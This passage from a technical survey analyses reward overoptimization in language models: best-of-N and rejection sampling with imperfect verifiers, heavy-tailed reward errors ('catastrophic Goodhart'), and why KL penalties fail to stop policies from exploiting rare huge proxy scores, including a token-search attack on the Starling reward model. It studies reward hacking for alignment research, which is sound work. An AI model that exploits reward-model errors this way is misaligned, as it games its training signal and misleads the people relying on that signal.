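where T′ is the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold for that rank. Q therefore rises with rank if the ROC curve gets steeper towards its strict end, where F is near zero. A curve that does this throughout is concave, meaning that it has no dents. Dorner and colleagues prove that with a concave ROC curve the accuracy of best-of-N never falls as N grows. This is the result about a rising Q in different terms.

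Their formula for the accuracy is

1 − (1−p)·N·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1−p)·(1−F) + p·(1−T(F)).

Here ψ(F) is the share of all answers that fail the threshold, so it is also the rank of an answer that barely passes. The integral adds up the chances that a wrong answer beats the N − 1 others.

At N = 2 the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1−p)·A, where A is the area under the ROC curve. This area equals the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, and people often use it to grade verifiers. At large N, the area no longer matters. The odds of a right answer approach

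T′(0) · p/(1−p),

the base policy's odds multiplied by the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end. With p = 0.2 the base odds are 1 to 4, so a slope of 36 brings the accuracy to 90% at most, and 99% would take a slope of 396. Accuracy approaches 100% only if the slope is infinite or if some right answers get scores that no wrong answer reaches.

The area A is a poor guide to accuracy at large N, as the earlier example with 49% right answers and 1% highly rated wrong ones shows. A is 0.98 in that example, but only wrong answers get the top score, so T′(0) is zero and the accuracy falls towards zero as N grows.

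Dorner and colleagues also prove that a verifier's accuracy at small N is almost no help in predicting its accuracy at large N. Unless a verifier's accuracy tends to 100% as N grows, one can construct two others that match its accuracy as closely as desired up to any chosen N, with one then tending to 0% and the other to 100%. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, a decline is ruled out, but an eventual climb to 100% is not. In one of their tests, several verifiers had nearly the same accuracy on a school mathematics question up to N = 3 and then diverged.

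The best possible result is a separate matter from the verifier's behavior. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the base policy's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve together determine the exact gap in average reward between a sampling method and the optimal policy.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a form of top-fraction sampling that draws answers until one passes a score threshold. If a share 1/M of answers pass, its accuracy is the average of Q over the top 1/M, and it takes M draws on average.

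Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws when the ROC curve is concave. With an average of N draws, both rules can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, but only rejection sampling applies that full factor to every answer in the top 1/N. If higher-ranked answers are always better, no rule with the same limit can be more accurate.

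If the top-ranked answers are bad, the same concentration does more damage. Take the curve with Q(u) = u up to rank 0.99 and zero above it, and read Q as the probability that an answer is right:

| Average number of draws | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best-of-N | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy, rejection sampling | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0 |

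Rejection sampling peaks higher, at 0.86 with about seven draws, but collapses sooner. At 100 draws, the threshold accepts only the flawed 1%.

Dorner and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, with language models rating the answers. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. This fits the theory, in which both rules approach the same limit. On individual questions, their formulas closely matched the simulated accuracies. However, they estimated each ROC curve from the same 1,000 answers that they used in the simulation, so the match is weak evidence of how well a measured curve would predict results on new answers.

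Rejection sampling is less convenient to run because the number of draws varies and the draws are hard to make in parallel. In their tests on whole datasets, Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 draws and counted the result as wrong if no answer had passed.

If the reward is 1 for answers that pass the threshold and 0 for the rest, the exponentially reweighted policy π_β approaches the output of rejection sampling as β shrinks to zero. Dorner and colleagues therefore suggest that the slope T′(0), which limits the accuracy of rejection sampling, might also limit what reinforcement learning can achieve with an imperfect verifier.

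## Light-tailed, heavy-tailed and quality-dependent errors

Whether the top-ranked answers are good depends on how the reward errors behave at extreme scores. The simplest model takes the proxy reward to be the true reward plus an independent error:

r̂ = r\* + error.

An answer with a very high score has a high true reward, a large positive error, or some of each. The most likely explanation depends on how quickly large values of the true reward and of the error become rare.

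### Why the shape of the tail matters

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts its intuition with normal distributions. Suppose the true reward and the error are both standard normal, and an answer's score, their sum, is 10. The density of an even split, 5 from each, is proportional to e^(−25). If one part supplies all 10, the density is proportional to e^(−50), so the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. Under a normal distribution, each further step from the mean is much less likely than the last, so fewer than 1% of the values beyond 4 standard deviations are also beyond 5. Extreme scores therefore come from true reward and error both being high.

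Now suppose that both densities fall off as 1/(1+|x|)⁴. The lopsided split is about 115 times as likely as the even one, so an extreme score comes nearly all from true reward or nearly all from error. If the error has the heavier tail, an extreme score nearly always comes from error. Because the error is independent of quality, an answer with such a score is no better than a random draw from the base policy. Thomas and Kwa call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

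The exponential distribution marks the boundary. If both densities fall as e^(−|x|), every way of dividing 10 into two positive parts is equally likely.

With independent errors, selection can't do worse on average than a random draw. For any given error, an answer passes a score threshold if its true reward is high enough, and this requirement can't lower the average true reward. "Catastrophic" therefore means losing all the improvement from selection, which returns the average true reward to that of a random draw.

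### Two theorems about very high scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about answers drawn at random from those that score at least t, as t grows without limit. This is top-fraction sampling with an ever smaller fraction. The limits also apply to best-of-N, because given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the base policy's answers that beat it. The runner-up's score acts as the threshold t and rises as N grows.

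Write V for the true reward and X for the error. The first theorem (their Theorem 5) assumes that:

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂. Roughly, when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is huge by itself.
- The tail of V is thinner than that of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

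The average true reward of the selected answers then tends to E[V], the base policy's average.

The proof divides the answers by their true reward. An answer of ordinary quality v needs an error above t − v to reach the threshold. A heavy tail falls so slowly far out that v barely changes the chance of such an error. For example, if P(X > x) falls as 1/x³ and t is 1,000, an answer with v = 5 is only 1.5% more likely to pass than one with v = 0. Selecting answers above the threshold therefore leaves the mix of ordinary answers almost unchanged. The rest of the proof shows that all other answers are too rare to affect the average, including those whose true reward alone nearly reaches t. Log-normal errors and errors with power-law tails are subexponential.

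The second theorem (their Theorem 6) makes these assumptions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean and no upper limit.
- P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0, so each further unit of error becomes ever harder to get. Normal errors meet this condition.

The average true reward of the selected answers then grows without limit. For any level c, however high, an answer with true reward below c needs an error above t − c to be selected, while an error of about t − c − 1 is enough for an answer with true reward above c + 1. By the third assumption, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one as t grows, so the share of selected answers with true reward below c goes to zero.

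Neither theorem covers errors with exponential tails, because these errors are not subexponential and the ratio in the last condition converges to a positive constant.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N for N up to 65,536, with 100 trials at each N. In most cases, true reward varied twice as much as the error. The selected sample's true reward kept rising with N when the errors were normal. When they were log-normal or Student-t, it rose and then fell, with the fall usually starting at an N of about 100 to 1,000. In one pairing, where true reward was itself fairly heavy-tailed, the peak came only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection never clearly raised true reward.

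### Three limits when true reward has a maximum

Many true rewards have a best possible value, such as 1 for a right answer. Gui and colleagues work out the limit for this case from the rate at which the error density falls:

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t),

where p(t) is the density of an error of size t. Explaining a score with one more unit of true reward takes one less unit of error. Far out in the tail, this makes the explanation more likely by a factor of roughly e^ψ. If ψ(t) tends to a limit λ, the average true reward at extreme scores tends to

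E[r\* · exp(λr\*)] / E[exp(λr\*)],

with both averages taken over the base policy's answers. For λ = 0 this is the base average, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the best possible true reward.

| Error distribution | Decay rate ψ(t) for large t | Limit of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | t/σ², which grows without limit | Best possible true reward |
| Laplace, scale b | 1/b | A plateau between the base average and the best |
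| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | about (ν+1)/t, which tends to 0 | Base average |
| Pareto, tail index α | (α+1)/t, which tends to 0 | Base average |

The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The Student-t distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails, which are heavier when ν is smaller.

For right-or-wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score s is right. They are the base odds multiplied by p(s−1)/p(s), where p is the error density, because a right answer with score s has an error of s − 1 and a wrong one has an error of s. Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers are right, so the base odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. With Laplace errors of scale 1, the multiplier is e, or 2.72, at every score of 1 or more. The odds become 1.16, so 54% of the answers at each of these scores are right. With scale 0.5, the multiplier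 is e², or 7.39, and 76% are right.

The next table gives the probability that an answer is right for three kinds of error, all with scale 1:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 41% | 66% | 84% | 97% | 99.98% |
| Laplace error | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Student-t error, ν = 3 | 43% | 57% | 56% | 48% | 39% |

With the Student-t error, a score of 10 is weaker evidence of a right answer than a score of 2.

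Gui and colleagues also prove that the average true reward never falls as the score rises if log p(t) is concave, meaning that ψ never decreases. Normal and Laplace errors both satisfy this condition. If log p(t) is not concave, the average falls somewhere for some true reward that takes only two values.

### How many samples it takes

The limits are a poor guide to accuracy at a practical number of samples, because best-of-N approaches them at very different speeds. In the example with Laplace errors of scale 1, the accuracy of best-of-N is within 0.72^N of its 54% limit, or about 0.14 percentage points at N = 20, so drawing more samples barely changes it.

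With normal errors, more samples always help, but slowly. In the same example, an answer with a score at the edge of the top thousandth is right 92% of the time, and one at the edge of the top millionth is right 98.5% of the time. If true reward is spread evenly over a range, the distance between the selected answer's true reward and the best possible value shrinks as σ/√(2·log N). Halving that distance requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

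When errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the gain over the base average eventually shrinks roughly as N^(−1/ν), and the best N depends mainly on ν. For answers that are right half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the noise hardly changes these values, although it lowers the accuracy at the best N. As a rough rule, the best N is 1 divided by the probability that a standard Student-t variable exceeds √ν. By this rule, it would be near 200 for ν = 10 and near 330,000 for ν = 30.

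A small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to change the limit of best-of-N accuracy as N grows. If 1 score in 10,000 has a Student-t error and the rest have normal errors, nearly all of the most extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed share, so accuracy eventually returns to the base average. At N = 100, however, accuracy is within 1 percentage point of what purely normal errors would give.

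### A test on 162 synthetic settings

Gui and colleagues checked the theory by simulating best-of-N for N up to 512, with 20,000 pools of answers in each setting. They combined three distributions of true reward (uniform, right-or-wrong and normal) with nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. The nine kinds of error were normal, Laplace, Student-t with six values of ν, and error proportional to the true reward.

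The true reward is evenly spread in 54 of the settings, which matches the assumptions of the theorem. In 24 of these, the true reward clearly fell from its peak by N = 512. These were all the settings with Student-t errors and ν of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, across all six correlations. With normal errors the true reward was highest at N = 512 in every setting, and with Laplace errors it levelled off without a clear fall.

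With ν = 10 there was no clear fall, and with ν = 30 the true reward was still rising at N = 512. The theory predicts a return to the base average in both cases, but the factor N^(−1/ν) explains why 512 samples are too few to show it. At N = 512 the factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5, 0.54 for ν = 10 and 0.81 for ν = 30. For ν = 30, N would have to be about 3 × 10³² to bring the factor down to 0.08. At any practical number of samples, an error distribution this close to normal behaves like a normal one, although it is heavy-tailed.

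A higher correlation between proxy and true reward delayed the fall in true reward and made it smaller. With ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss at N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. A more accurate reward model is therefore worth having even if its errors keep the same heavy tail. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the loss was only 0.02.

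### When true reward has no maximum

If true reward has no upper limit, the result of selection depends on both its tail and the error's tail. When errors are normal, the second theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the true reward of the selected answers grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

Laplace errors can still make the average true reward plateau as the score rises. If true reward is standard normal and the error has scale b, the true reward at extreme scores averages 1/b. When the error has the same variance as the true reward, b is 0.71 and the plateau is 1.41 standard deviations above the base average. With a normal error of the same variance, the average true reward would keep rising with the score.

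Heavy-tailed errors are less harmful when true reward is heavy-tailed too. Suppose both have power-law tails in which P(X > x) falls as 1/x³, but the errors are twice as large. An extreme score is then 8 times as likely to come from a large error as from a large true reward. Since 1 extreme score in 9 still comes from a large true reward, the average true reward grows in proportion to the score. The first theorem doesn't apply here because it requires true reward to have a clearly thinner tail than the error. If true reward has the clearly heavier tail, nearly every extreme score comes from a large true reward.

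In the simulations with normally distributed true reward, 17 of 54 settings showed a clear fall by N = 512, compared with 28 of 54 for right-or-wrong answers.

A model with a limited answer length can write only finitely many answers, so both rewards and errors are bounded. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

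### When wrong answers have noisier scores

The results so far assume that the errors follow the same distribution for good and bad answers. If the distributions differ, even normally distributed errors can ruin hard selection.

Suppose half of the base policy's answers are right. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The probability that an answer is right peaks at 70%, at a score of 1.33. At a score of 2, the density is 0.242 for right answers and 0.121 for wrong ones, so the probability is 67%. At a score of 6, the probability is below 0.1%, because that score is five standard deviations above the mean for right answers but only three for wrong ones.

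Best-of-N is therefore useful only for very small N:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Unlike heavy-tailed independent errors, which bring the accuracy back to 50%, these errors push it towards zero.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that the error is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation σ(r) varies continuously with the true reward r and is largest at a single value. As N grows, the true reward of the winner tends to that value, whether it is good or bad. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the density of a score s for an answer with true reward r:

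−(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²) − log σ(r), plus a constant.

For large s, the first term is about −s²/(2σ(r)²), so a larger σ(r) gives an advantage that grows with s², while a higher true reward gives one that grows only with s. An extreme score is therefore evidence first of a heavy tail, then of a large spread, and only then of a high true reward.

They tested this in 12 further settings with true reward spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. In the six settings where the noise was largest for the best answers, the true reward of the selected answer was highest at N = 512. In the six where it was largest for the worst answers, four showed a clear fall from peaks between N = 4 and N = 32. The theory predicts a fall beyond N = 512 in the other two, which had the highest correlations. The largest fall was 1.94. Since even a perfect answer is only 1.73 above the average, best-of-N must have ended up worse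 than a random draw in that setting. In one of the four settings with a clear fall, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Larger errors at both extremes of quality are not always a problem. In the settings where the error was proportional to true reward, the best and worst answers had equally noisy scores, so selection favored the best answers because their true reward was higher. Selection kept improving when true reward was evenly spread or normally distributed.

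The difference in spread can also help selection. If the right and wrong answers in the example swap distributions, right answers have the lower average score but the wider spread. Each accuracy in the table becomes 100% minus its old value, so best-of-N accuracy drops to 41% at N = 3 but rises to 97% at N = 256.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rough formula for the N at which wrong answers overtake right ones when both have normal scores. If right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong ones have a lower mean μ₀ and a larger standard deviation σ₀, it is

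N ≈ exp[ (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) ].

The formula marks a crossover, not the exact best budget. In the example it gives 1.6, while the best budget is 3. The result is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 2, the formula would give about 270,000.

The same paper used six reward models to score 10,000 sampled answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, the pattern that leads to reward hacking when scores are normally distributed. Hard selection could still work on most problems, because the variance mainly reflects ordinary scores, and real scores may not stay normal far into the tail. A small difference in variance may also matter only with more samples than anyone uses, which fits Gui and colleagues' finding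 that failures were rare in pools of 32 answers.

### Why unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough

Full independence is a strong assumption, but it can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that the errors average zero and are light-tailed at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true reward V is standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise the score is exact.

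If all answers had independent errors of variance 4, the true reward would average one fifth of the score and would grow without limit. In the counterexample, an answer with V = 10 has a one-in-10²³ chance of being drawn from the base policy, whereas an ordinary answer can reach a score of 10 with an error of about 4.5 standard deviations. Nearly all extreme scores therefore come from ordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average true reward at 0, but it is 1, because the noisy answers with V close to 1 need the smallest errors and so dominate at extreme scores. Either way, the gain stops at a modest level. Removing the errors on the very best answers makes hard selection worse here, because those answers no longer benefit from overestimates while their mediocre competitors still do.

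Selection can also do unlimited harm when the scores are unbiased. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets finding an example as an exercise, and the following one works. Let the true reward V have density ½·e^(−|v|), so that its average is 0. Answers with V ≥ 0 get exact scores. For an answer with V = v < 0, the error is plus or minus (v² − v) with equal probability, so it averages zero. When the error is positive, the score is v + (v² − v) = v². So an answer with a true reward of −5 has a 50% chance of scoring 25.

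A good answer scores at least 25 only if its true reward is at least 25, which has probability ½·e^(−25), or 7 in a trillion. A bad answer scores that high with probability ¼·e^(−5), or 0.17%. Nearly all answers above that threshold are therefore bad, with an average true reward of −6. At a threshold of 100 the average is −11, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises. The errors are unbiased and can take only two values for any given true reward, so these low true rewards result entirely from how the size of the errors depends on quality.

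### The tail of the score and the tail of the error

An operator can see the distribution of proxy scores but not that of the errors. If the errors are independent of true reward, light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors, because a heavy-tailed error would make the score heavy-tailed too. Heavy-tailed scores, however, do not imply heavy-tailed errors. Without independence, even light-tailed scores can hide heavy-tailed errors, because a large positive error might always occur with an equally large negative true reward that cancels it. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible but unusual.

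A heavy-tailed score does not imply heavy-tailed errors, even when the errors are independent of the true reward, because the true reward may itself be heavy-tailed. For right-or-wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that best-of-N can keep improving under heavy-tailed scores as long as correct answers dominate the highest scores.

The tail of the score can't by itself determine how well best-of-N works, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. Replacing every score by its rank removes a heavy tail but doesn't change which answer is chosen. Capping or compressing the scores therefore can't protect best-of-N unless it creates ties. When answers are either right or wrong, the result depends on how common right answers are relative to wrong ones at each score, and no rescaling changes that. Gui and colleagues tried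 to predict from the spread of the top scores where a smaller N would help, but the prediction was no better than chance. Training with a KL penalty, however, uses the sizes of the scores, so the tail can matter there.

Measured scores have mostly looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and scored them with the Starling 7B reward model. The scores were close to normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the results for Starling were ambiguous, while a smaller reward model's scores were nearly normal. Samples of this size provide little evidence about answers rarer than about 1 in 10,000.

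These measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under hard selection. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true reward should keep rising as selection gets harder. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depended on quality, since the features that inflate an answer's score may also make the answer worse. They also say the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

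## Why a KL limit fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed

Developers who train a language model against a reward score usually add a penalty on KL divergence, hoping that a policy close to the base policy can't gain much from the score's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average score but almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no more true reward. Best-of-N can't produce such policies, but with independent heavy-tailed errors, its gains in true reward also eventually disappear as N grows.

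### A large gain in score for almost no KL divergence

Suppose for now that the score is all error, with no true reward, and that the error X follows a Pareto distribution with P(X > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. The average error is 2. A new policy raises the probability of an error above t = 1,000,000 from 1 in a trillion to 10/t, or 1 in 100,000. It keeps the relative probabilities the same within the group above t and within the group below it.

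Errors above t average 2t, or 2 million here, so the change raises the average score by about (10/t)·2t = 20. To find the cost, write p = 10/t for the new probability of the upper group and q = 1/t² for the old one:

KL = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)).

The first term is 0.00001 · log(10,000,000), or 0.00016, and the second is −0.00001. The total is 0.00015 nats, whereas best-of-2 already uses 0.19.

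| Threshold t | Base probability of an error above t | New probability | Density ratio above t | Rise in average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

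The average score can also rise while the KL divergence shrinks as t grows. If the new probability is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the average score rises by about 2·t^0.2. At t = 10²⁰, the rise is 20,000 for a KL divergence of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that, for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any KL limit above zero allows some distribution whose mean exceeds any chosen target, however high.

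Theorem 3 extends this result to language models, which choose one token at a time. The score depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight whole answers by their scores, as above. A model that picks each next token with its probability under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far, reproduces that distribution exactly. The reweighting multiplies the probabilities of answers with equal scores by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions is the same for answers as for scores.

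### Why exponential decay prevents this

Moving probability c/t beyond a distant threshold t costs roughly

(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

The required KL divergence therefore depends on how log(1/P(X > t)) compares with t. For the Pareto error, this logarithm is 2·log t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. If P(X > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t, and the KL divergence stays near c nats however large t is. For a normal error, the logarithm is about t²/2, and the KL divergence grows in proportion to t.

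Kwa and colleagues call the distribution of X heavy-tailed if, for every a above zero, e^(at)·P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases. This means that log(1/P(X > t)) eventually drops below a·t, however small a is. The KL divergence then drops below a·c for every a, so it goes to zero as t increases.

By Theorem 2, if the score is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score for every policy, and the possible gain shrinks to zero with the KL divergence. The inequality behind the square-root law gives a short proof. For every β, it limits the average score to β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β · log Z, where Z is the base-policy average of exp(r̂/β). With a light-tailed score, Z is finite once β is large enough, so the inequality sets a ceiling. With a heavy-tailed score, Z is infinite for every β, and there is no ceiling.

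For an exponential error with mean 1, raising the mean to m requires a KL divergence of at least m − 1 − log m nats. Raising the mean by 20 therefore requires about 17 nats, about 100,000 times as much as in the Pareto example. With a KL limit of 0.00015 nats, the mean can rise by at most 0.017.

A stronger penalty doesn't help when the score is heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), an online post that presented these results before the paper, points out that the average score minus β times the KL divergence then has no maximum. For any β and any policy, another policy has a higher average score and a negligible penalty. The exponentially reweighted policy π_β doesn't exist either, because its formula divides by Z, which is infinite.

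### What happens to true reward

Corollary 1 applies Theorem 2 to the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy has almost the same average true reward, whatever its proxy reward. If the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the square-root law limits the rise in its average to 0.017σ at a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, while the score in the example rises by 20. For right-or-wrong answers, accuracy can change by at most 0.9 percentage points at the same divergence.

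This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. The limits on how far true reward can rise also apply to how far it can fall, so the operator loses only the hoped-for improvement. If true reward is itself heavy-tailed, however, it could rise or fall by any amount. A co-author explains in a comment under the post that limiting KL divergence places essentially no limit on the average of any heavy-tailed quantity.

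Theorem 4 is the favourable counterpart. It assumes that true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, that true reward has no upper limit, and that scores vary continuously. As β falls to zero, the true reward of the best policy then grows without limit. The reason is that the weight of an answer splits into two factors:

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r\*/β) · exp(error/β).

Because the error is independent of true reward, its factor does not affect the distribution of true reward. The policy π_β therefore has the same true reward as it would with a perfect score, but uses more KL divergence. If true reward and error are both normal with standard deviation 1, then β = 0.5 raises true reward by 2 and uses 4 nats of KL divergence, half of it due to the error. With β = 0.25, true reward rises by 4 and the KL divergence is 16 nats.

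The theorem is stated for all light-tailed errors, but it requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. For a Laplace error with scale b, the average of exp(error/β) is infinite when β is b or less, so there is again no best policy. If true reward is standard normal, its average rises only towards 1/b as β falls to b. The true reward of answers with extreme scores approaches the same limit under this error.

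### Why best-of-N cannot reach these policies

Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was before selection. It would need an N of at least 10 million to reach the policy in the last row of the table, and its KL divergence would then be 15 nats. With N = 100, errors above 1,000,000 have a probability of at most 1 in 10 billion and add no more than 0.0002 to the average score.

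Best-of-N can still select answers with large errors, but only at a much larger KL divergence. The highest of N Pareto errors averages about 1.77·√N, so raising the average error by 20 takes N = 154. The KL divergence is then 4.0 nats, about 27,000 times that of the policy in the last row. A small KL divergence from best-of-N therefore means that N is small and that no rare answer has become common.

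For the same reason, the post recommends capping the density ratio, and it notes that top-fraction sampling works similarly. If no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy, the average Pareto error can't exceed 20, compared with 2 under the base policy.

The problem comes back if a system uses best-of-N only with probability ε and returns a random answer otherwise. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to show that an information measure based on KL divergence can stay bounded while the selected value grows without limit. With Pareto errors, N = 100 million and ε = 0.01, the average score rises by about 177, while the KL divergence is at most 1% of best-of-N's, or 0.17 nats. The density ratio, however, can reach about a million.

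Zhang, Li and colleagues also prove a limit for ordinary best-of-N. It applies to scores for which P(|X| > t) is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K is a constant and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The average winning score then grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, going from N = 1,000 to N = 1,000,000 increases (log N)^(1/θ) only fourfold. They conclude that best-of-N avoids the kind of severe failure that KL-penalized training can suffer. But the theorem limits only the proxy reward, so best-of-N may still lose all its gain in true reward. The theorem also doesn't cover power-law tails such as the Pareto example, where the winning score grows with √N.

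### Whether a bounded score is enough

Every score used in practice is bounded. If the scores lie in a range of width B, no policy can raise the average score by more than B·√(KL/2). The gain therefore goes to zero as the KL divergence does, and Theorem 1 does not apply.

A high bound on the score offers little protection in practice. Suppose the system cuts off the Pareto scores at 1,000. A policy that returns an answer with the maximum score 2% of the time still raises the average by 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.18 nats. With a cutoff of 100, the same rise takes less than 1.4 nats, far below the 17 nats that exponential errors would require. Only a tight cutoff helps much. With a cutoff of 10, the average can't rise by more than 8.1, however large the KL divergence. A bounded score can therefore behave like a heavy-tailed one wherever its bound is large compared with ordinary differences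 between answers.

It also matters whether the bound applies to each answer's score or to the average score. Kwa and colleagues consider a training objective that maps the average score into a fixed range and subtracts the KL divergence. Under this objective, near-optimal policies all have almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward, because rare huge errors can push the average to the top of the range with very little divergence.

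Clipping reward scores discards useful information when the large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped profits would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

"Heavy-tailed" sometimes has a different meaning for bounded scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales scores to between 0 and 1 and models the chance that a score is within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). It calls the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. With κ = 2, 10% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.5 only 1 in 10,000 do. The paper's estimates of κ varied widely across 500 prompts, but they can't show the kind of tail that Theorem 1 requires because no score exceeds 1.

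### Measured tails of reward models

Theorem 1 depends directly on the tail of the proxy reward under the base policy, which an operator can sample, rather than on the tail of the error. If the proxy reward's tail is light, no policy with a tiny KL divergence can have a huge proxy reward, even if the errors depend on quality. Light-tailed scores therefore rule out this failure, but true reward can still fall at larger KL divergences, as Gao and colleagues measured.

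Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator in the tail measurements mentioned earlier, on Starling 7B and a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. The estimator divides each of the k highest scores by the next highest score after them, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If P(X > x) falls as 1/x^α, the estimate stays near 1/α over a range of k. For a light tail, it keeps falling as k shrinks. A standard normal distribution gives about 0.13 for the top 1% of values and 0.08 for the top 0.1%, so a single low estimate is not enough to tell whether the tail is heavy or light.

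| Reward model | Texts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat | Close to normal; the Hill estimate never settles |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Heavier than normal; the Hill estimate is near 0.20 over part of the range and fluctuates elsewhere |
| Pythia 1.4B | Random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Close to normal |

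A stable Hill estimate of 0.20 would mean a power-law tail with α = 5. The evidence for such a tail is weak, and Kwa and colleagues consider the chat model's texts more relevant than random tokens, which nobody uses as a base policy. The Hill estimator is also awkward for reward models because adding a constant to every score changes the estimate but not the ranking or the shape of the tail. Hsu and colleagues apply a version of the estimator to the distance from the maximum score and warn that it is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

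Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs to Starling by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The best input scored 2.24, but its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1340). A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score, far less than ordinary selection gains at the same KL divergence.

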